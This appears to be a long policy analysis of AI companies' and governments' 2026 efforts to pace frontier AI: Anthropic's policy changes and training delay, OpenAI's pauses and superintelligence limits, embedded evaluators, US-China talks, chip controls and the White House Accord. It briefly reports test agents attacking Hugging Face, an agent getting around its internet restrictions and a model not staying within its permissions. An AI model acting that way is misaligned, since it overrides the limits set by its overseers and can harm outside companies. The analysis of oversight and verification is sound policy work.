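In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it couldn't provide the safeguards the policy required, whatever its rivals were doing. Other companies wrote similar "if-then" commitments, which require a safeguard if a model has a particular dangerous ability. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that many of these commitments were vague and poorly justified. He defended them as first attempts that companies could improve through use, since mature risk management might take decades to develop.

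Anthropic was free to revise its pledge, and in February 2026 it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its policy now follows the lead-dependent reading of the restricted-first problem.

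Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. The post objects that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### What a promise to stop together needs

If Alder and Birch each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They need a trigger that both can see, such as a date, a failed test or a measured level of ability. "When somebody builds a dangerous agent" is a poor trigger, because the company that built the agent has a strong incentive to dispute the description.

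A pledge also has to specify how many companies must agree before it takes effect. If four companies each have an independent 80% chance of accepting, a pledge that requires all four has a 41% chance of taking effect. One that requires any three has an 82% chance, but a company that refuses may then carry on alone and overtake the others.

Each company must also be able to check that the others have stopped. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says that the company increasingly has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in that position may suspect that its rivals are training in secret and resume its own work as a precaution.

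Alaga and Schuett consider competition law an especially serious obstacle to their scheme. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better products looks like such an agreement. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 an engineers' society told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheaply designed structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe.

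A company that decides by itself to stop makes no agreement with its rivals, so it faces much less antitrust risk. Publicly offering to stop if a named rival stops is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a coupon publisher, of using an investor call to invite its competitor to collude over prices. A shared safety standard would probably be easier to defend in court than a promise to produce nothing for six months. Congress could also exempt an agreement from antitrust law or impose the pause itself through regulation.

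Developers mostly avoided the legal problem in 2026 by acting unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Pauses and appeals from July to September 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, rewards a model for actions that succeed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI began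 releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run restarted.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had considered the 2023 letter premature because models then couldn't act as coherent agents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes his change of mind to the attack on Hugging Face and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Amodei said this had begun across the industry.

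Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. ABC News reported that Amodei thought China would most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder to negotiate, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

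The chief executives of rival companies responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't join them, and three days later he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

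Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Later in September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

That wording seems to have left OpenAI free to let a model answer questions without tools, so its most capable systems may for a time have served only as something like oracles. OpenAI did this to contain them, though, and announced no plan to use them as restricted AI. Its November statement said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but not how large the disadvantage was or how long the pause lasted. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within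 its permissions in internal tests.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

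The model may arrive less than six weeks late. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects had continued and would make up part of the loss.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to. Anthropic's commitment to the longer wait is therefore conditional on Congress passing such a law.

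Häggström calculates how much delay the short wait could add. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He generously assumes that no progress happens during a wait. In practice, researchers would continue with the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old one would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait delays them by only 2.3 days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, each wait delays them by 12.6 days.

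| Wait after each new model | Delay over six generations if the new model speeds research by 20% | If it makes research ten times faster | If all progress stops during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 76 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 324 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 486 days | 540 days |

The wait therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. It also suits a restricted-first plan, because Alder could use a new oracle for alignment research immediately, while Birch would have to wait before using a new agent to build its successor. But someone would have to decide which research counts as alignment, and Birch could call a better training method a safety improvement.

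Amodei also proposes either capping the computing power that companies use to increase capability or blocking models that reach a set level of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second, according to UA.News. Alder should too, because a cap on computing power would slow an oracle as much as an agent, while a rule about safeguards would let a safer design proceed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

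In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. These are outsiders who have offices, access badges and laptops at a company and check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

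A six-week halt offsets only part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. At twice the earlier speed, it loses as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have a year before. But even if the halt stopped all progress, Anthropic would advance about 77% further over a year than at its old pace, or 15% further at the low end of METR's range.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed companies' promise to give evaluators access in his newsletter, thezvi, but he thinks they have not fully kept it because full access would expose valuable intellectual property. States face the same difficulty when they consider admitting weapons inspectors.

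The political scientist Dave Karpf is more sceptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned but thinks Amodei puts his company's commercial ambitions first. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them and can fine the banks heavily. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk may soon apply to join them. Karpf instead compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

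Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's word about the six-week delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, none of them saw the original November date. However, in a filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal penalties. No one has been named to check that the 14-day wait is observed. An evaluator could verify much of it by reading a log of which research jobs used the new model, but would still have to judge whether a job labelled "safety" belonged under the exemption.

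### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's statement appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) attributes the statement to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They didn't mention Amodei. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

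This gives the trigger that a conditional promise needs, if companies can measure it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. To use it as a common measure, they would have to agree on the test text and on how to divide it into pieces.

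Perplexity is an awkward measure for a plan that favours restricted AI, because it measures how well a model predicts, which is a Scientist AI's purpose, and not whether the model pursues goals. Alder's oracle could reach a threshold early because it predicts well. Birch could stay below the threshold and still turn its model into a dangerous agent by rewarding successful actions, which need not improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. The other tests would have to measure agency, and the monitoring requirement would have to give Alder credit for an honest design.

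OpenAI's proposal also has no enforcer. Altman and Brockman didn't say what government should do or what would happen to a company that passed a threshold without safeguards. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

### What the companies released meanwhile

The industry kept releasing models throughout these months. Tech Trenches gives the dates of Anthropic's releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary hostile to Amodei, lists Google's.

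| Period in 2026 | Act of restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| August to early September | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| September | Amodei calls for a slower pace on the 12th | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd |
| Late September to November | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Google releases four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
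| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th |

None of these releases necessarily broke a promise. Anthropic delayed a model it had not begun to train, and the models it sold in November already existed. It has also given up sales. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November.

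Delaying a release helps Alder less than delaying training. A company that keeps a finished agent off the market loses revenue, but can still use the agent privately to build the next one. Google's releases also show that a public endorsement does little to constrain a company. Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay, and in the same month his Google colleague Logan Kilpatrick said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

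### Too small, or too convenient

Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if he no longer believed companies could do so safely.

Instead he relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that this can work when a practice requires little of a company, such as a few desks and laptops. Waiting a year for restricted AI would demand far more of a rival.

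Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, and that by racing towards it the company encourages others to race to superintelligence. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. In that case, Amodei could no longer cite the fear of authoritarian states and would have to rely on his other two reasons. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if safe development is impossible.

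Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals continue. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without conditions. If several companies are within months of one another, one company's withdrawal would hardly delay the first dangerous system. But it would remove one possible source of disaster, and it might alarm governments enough to act. Whether these benefits outweigh Anthropic's influence over its rivals depends on whether a race to the top can lead companies to hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. So far, it has led to a few weeks of such restraint.

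Other critics question Anthropic's motives. In 2025, Sacks accused the company of frightening the public to shape regulation to its advantage. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and his colleagues weren't faking their concern. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, instead warned Freedom Bunker's readers that Amodei wants to give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control them.

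The suspicion has some support. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden some state safety rules and let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An Anthropic representative then promised to revise the part about state rules, and Amodei wrote in his second essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Under the draft's standard, Alder could hardly have used the law to hold Birch back, because the danger from an unfinished agent can seldom be proved imminent.

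Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the price can't be used to work out how much the delay cost.

### How the companies used the time

None of the work the companies have described was research on restricted AI. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of Anthropic's work. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security problems and begun replacing outside software with its own. It was also improving its training data and reinforcement learning, and checking whether new methods would make models harder to monitor.

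OpenAI's Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Some of this would help Alder indirectly. A restricted-first developer also has to prevent theft, and the filters that Anthropic wants to improve before releasing new models do a narrow version of what Bengio's guardrail would do, since they predict whether a request is harmful. But both companies were making agents safer to build and sell. Neither announced that it was building a non-agentic system to find out how to make the next generation of AI safe.

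The time was also too short for that. Six weeks is about 15% of the nine months in the shortest restricted-AI programme considered earlier, and OpenAI's August pause is about 5%. Adding staff would only partly make up for the shortage of time. A hundred people working for six weeks supply about 24,000 hours, nearly four times the hours needed to test by hand all the alignment methods in Chen and colleagues' study. But Bengio expects the agentic version of his system to take years, and much of that time would go on experiments whose results determine what to try next.

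By Amodei's figures, no American company has a long enough lead to do nine months of restricted work alone, unless its rivals need much longer than that lead to catch up. A law that slowed every American company equally would let them use their joint lead over China. A lead of 6–12 months could cover the nine-month programme only towards the upper end of that range. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train on American models' answers could secure a lead of 12–24 months, which might be enough for an 18-month programme but not a 30-month one.

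Six weeks would be enough to run the comparison of small models that Bengio has planned, which would test whether the longer programme is worthwhile. Training one model of ten billion parameters on 1,600 H100 chips would take about two hours, though preparing the data would take longer. A company that has postponed pretraining is also in an unusually good position to use the result, because Scientist AI changes the training objective, which a developer has to choose before pretraining begins.

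## What governments have done

Only a government can force every developer on its territory to slow down at once. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had done so. The two countries had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, and six American companies had accepted voluntary safety controls.

| Route | What exists | What people have proposed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
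| Pause by the United States and China | Talks on AI risks, and a plan for a channel to report incidents | Joint guidelines and preparation for verification | A limit on development, inspections, and an American president who wants either |
| International project | No project with the power to stop outside development | The consortium and the Western project described earlier | Members, money and a ban on rival projects |
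| Nationalised American project | Military contracts, and orders about who may buy or use AI | A crash programme like the Manhattan Project | Government control over what companies train |
| Law slowing all American developers | A voluntary accord on safety controls | Waiting periods, tests before release, a ban on data centres | Enough votes to overcome a veto |

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

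Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials argued that such talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Beijing therefore has a reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with weapons inspections.

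Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first exchange in September, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. The US government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence".

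On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the meeting. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day, or what they discussed if they did. The agenda Bessent described included no limit on training, computing power or the speed of research, so even a successful meeting on those subjects would not have slowed AI development.

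The incident channel is also unfinished. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the two governments had not set a starting date, defined which incidents would justify using the channel, or specified what information they would share. Seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

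Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other side, and assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent that broke into websites or other internet resources in either country.

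The channel would help a pause only indirectly. A government might use it to report an accident, but one attempting a breakout would not disclose it. Still, any agreement needs a quick way for governments to ask about a suspicious data centre, because slow responses shorten a pause in Gan's model. Officials who had already handled real incidents together might respond faster.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had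 explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. As evidence about a pause, the reported agreement shows that the two presidents can agree on a principle that requires little sacrifice from either.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. He did not call for slower development.

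In June 2026, Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself* proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down together, if they could verify one another's compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which is not a statement of Chinese government policy, raised three practical objections. The first is that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and no independent body exists to check them. The second is that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The third is that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would remain outside any agreement among the leading companies.

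The objection about secrecy is weaker for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide. Most of the thousands of smaller developers lack the chips for such runs, although their research could help others. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because the United States and China did not hold their first exchange until about four months after agreeing to talk.

The Fudan assessment also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had filed for a stock market listing three days before it published its appeal, and released two new models five days after the appeal. A Chinese official who shares this suspicion may see an American offer to pause as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The offer would be more convincing if American companies had already accepted a limit that required some sacrifice.

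Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks an enforceable agreement is politically impossible for the United States and China at present. In its view, the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training processes. The institute expects any lasting international rules to come in response to a crisis.

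If China won't let inspectors see its training code, they can't approve a full-scale oracle, though they can verify a general halt mostly without that access. Beijing might therefore find a pause with no exemption for restricted AI easier to accept, unless it trusted inspection software that reported only whether a system passed.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next US-China talks cover a less intrusive subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could delay sales of Birch's agent, but not its private use in research.

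### How chip controls help and hinder

The United States has done more to slow Chinese AI than to slow its own. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

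Chip controls lengthen the American lead by slowing China's own research. In Gan's model, the lead grows by only about six weeks if the follower's research speed falls by a quarter, because a follower that mostly copies can keep copying. The controls may matter more for keeping China from matching American computing power, since equal computing power would let it catch up quickly without copying.

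They also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Beijing can retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The same officials run the trade and AI talks, so a dispute over chips could hold up both.

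Verification may also become harder. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Governments can trace Nvidia's chips through a handful of suppliers outside China, but inspectors would need Chinese records and access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there. An agreement will therefore depend more on Chinese cooperation as China's chip industry becomes more successful.

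A longer American lead could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that talks are difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China stopped believing this, it might accept a deal more readily, as the players representing China did in one of the AI Futures Project's war games. But an American government confident of winning would have less reason to offer a deal. Bessent already describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

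Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls in exchange for inspections. Trump instead suggested in a Fox News interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If Washington allowed sales on those terms, it would give up something valuable without getting any limit on Chinese AI in return.

### The White House Accord

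Within the United States, Trump has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

Officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out on 3 December, as CNA (2026) reported.

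| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

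None of these milestones limits what a company may train or how quickly. The White House statement also included no penalty for missing a date and no duty to stop if an auditor finds something dangerous. Each company hires its own auditor, so Karpf's comparison with Enron's accountants applies here too.

If the six companies ever promised to stop together, the auditors could still check that each had stopped, provided that they had access to training and used the same definition of stopping.

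### The president and Congress

Trump opposes stronger measures. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it carefully. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In his executive order of 2 June, he acknowledged that frontier models endanger national security but favoured voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval before release.

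Republican losses in November's midterm elections will give Democrats more influence in Congress from January 2027. Democratic voters are more likely than Republican voters to want AI companies to slow down, and some Democrats in Congress want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

A Democratic majority in Congress couldn't pass a law limiting the pace of AI alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Trump could veto anything that passed. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, such a law would need many Republican votes, which might come after a serious accident.

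Some Republicans support compulsory rules. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. It would also require officials to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

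Testing before deployment would do little about internal research. Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses that research more directly. A proposed ban on AI data centres would slow the development of oracles as much as that of agents.

### How close the United States is to a nationalised project

The US government has put pressure on Anthropic, an AI company that forbids customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove both restrictions, and it refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. In June, the government also ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

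On 1 May the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies, including Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks.

These measures determine who may buy or use a model. In a nationalised project, the government would also control the chips, the researchers and what companies train. No such project exists. The companies remain privately owned and compete for government contracts, so government spending may intensify the race that a nationalised project would end.

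The dispute with Anthropic is also a warning about what officials might do with such a project. They used their power over the company to try to remove limits on AI, including one on autonomous weapons. A restricted-first plan would need the government to impose stricter limits than companies choose, and keep them in place while foreign rivals caught up.

### What the United Nations and the European Union can impose

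The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can order a developer to stop. Chatham House warns that UN negotiations, which work by consensus, tend to settle on whatever the least willing countries will accept. The panel could still help a later agreement if it gave governments a common account of the danger.

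The European Union can enforce rules on AI developers, but mainly in its own market. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and require them to withdraw a model from sale. These powers give a company a strong reason to meet European rules before it sells an agent in Europe, but they do not stop a company in California from training the agent or using it there for research.

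Chatham House doubts that the EU will use even these powers forcefully. It cites pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and a budget of €1 billion for enforcing and implementing the AI Act. The EU also has few frontier developers of its own to slow down.

The Netherlands, a member state, has more direct influence over the pace of AI development. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse to license exports of these machines. It has used this power to restrict sales to China. The Netherlands could also help enforce a cap on chip production under an international pause, but it would have little chance of imposing a pause on the United States.

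### Preparing for an agreement that nobody has yet made

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has since suggested how the government could prepare. IFP is unsure how much faster AI will improve once it automates AI research. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress has already accelerated, but as of August the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration. IFP therefore recommends steps worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small.

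Under IFP's plan, the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Pacing would begin only if companies crossed a threshold. The government would then give them incentives to move chips and staff into other work, such as spreading existing AI, building new applications, or doing research to make further automation safer. IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

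This could give Alder money and chips, because research on restricted AI would probably count as safety work. Birch might put its own resources into selling the agents it already had. This would slow its progress towards more powerful agents, although it could use the revenue to buy more chips for later.

Several of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would receive at least $84 million a year. Together with industry, it would lead a consortium to develop verification tools and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. The testing body's proposed minimum annual budget is roughly what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest every hour in 2026, based on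 the annual total of about $725 billion reported by Tom's Hardware.

The verifiable data centre may be the most useful of these proposals for a restricted-first plan, because it could be the monitored site that an exemption for restricted AI would need. The United States could build and test it before China agreed to anything, then invite Chinese engineers to look for weaknesses.

IFP also wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, but it recommends tighter chip controls as well, to give the United States more time and leverage. The November rule showed how easily such controls can interfere with the dialogue. Washington could reduce the conflict by telling Beijing in advance which controls it would relax and what inspections it would want in return.

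### Whether any government treats restricted AI differently

No government appears to have created a separate legal category for restricted AI. IFP's summary of its proposals doesn't distinguish it from agents either.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making an exception for restricted AI. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. When classifying a model, the Commission can consider how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Alder could make that case for a full-scale oracle, but the Commission might reply that an owner could easily turn the oracle into an agent.

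The White House Accord would also be easier for Alder to follow than for Birch, since an oracle with no access to other computers is unlikely to enter them unexpectedly. But this does not give Alder much more time, because Birch can comply with the Accord and still keep building agents.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen distinguishes between advice and action, but only in war. An AI could recommend a major military operation, but a person would have to take part in the decision to launch it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on an AI's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make. A general could then comply with the understanding by approving whatever the AI recommended.
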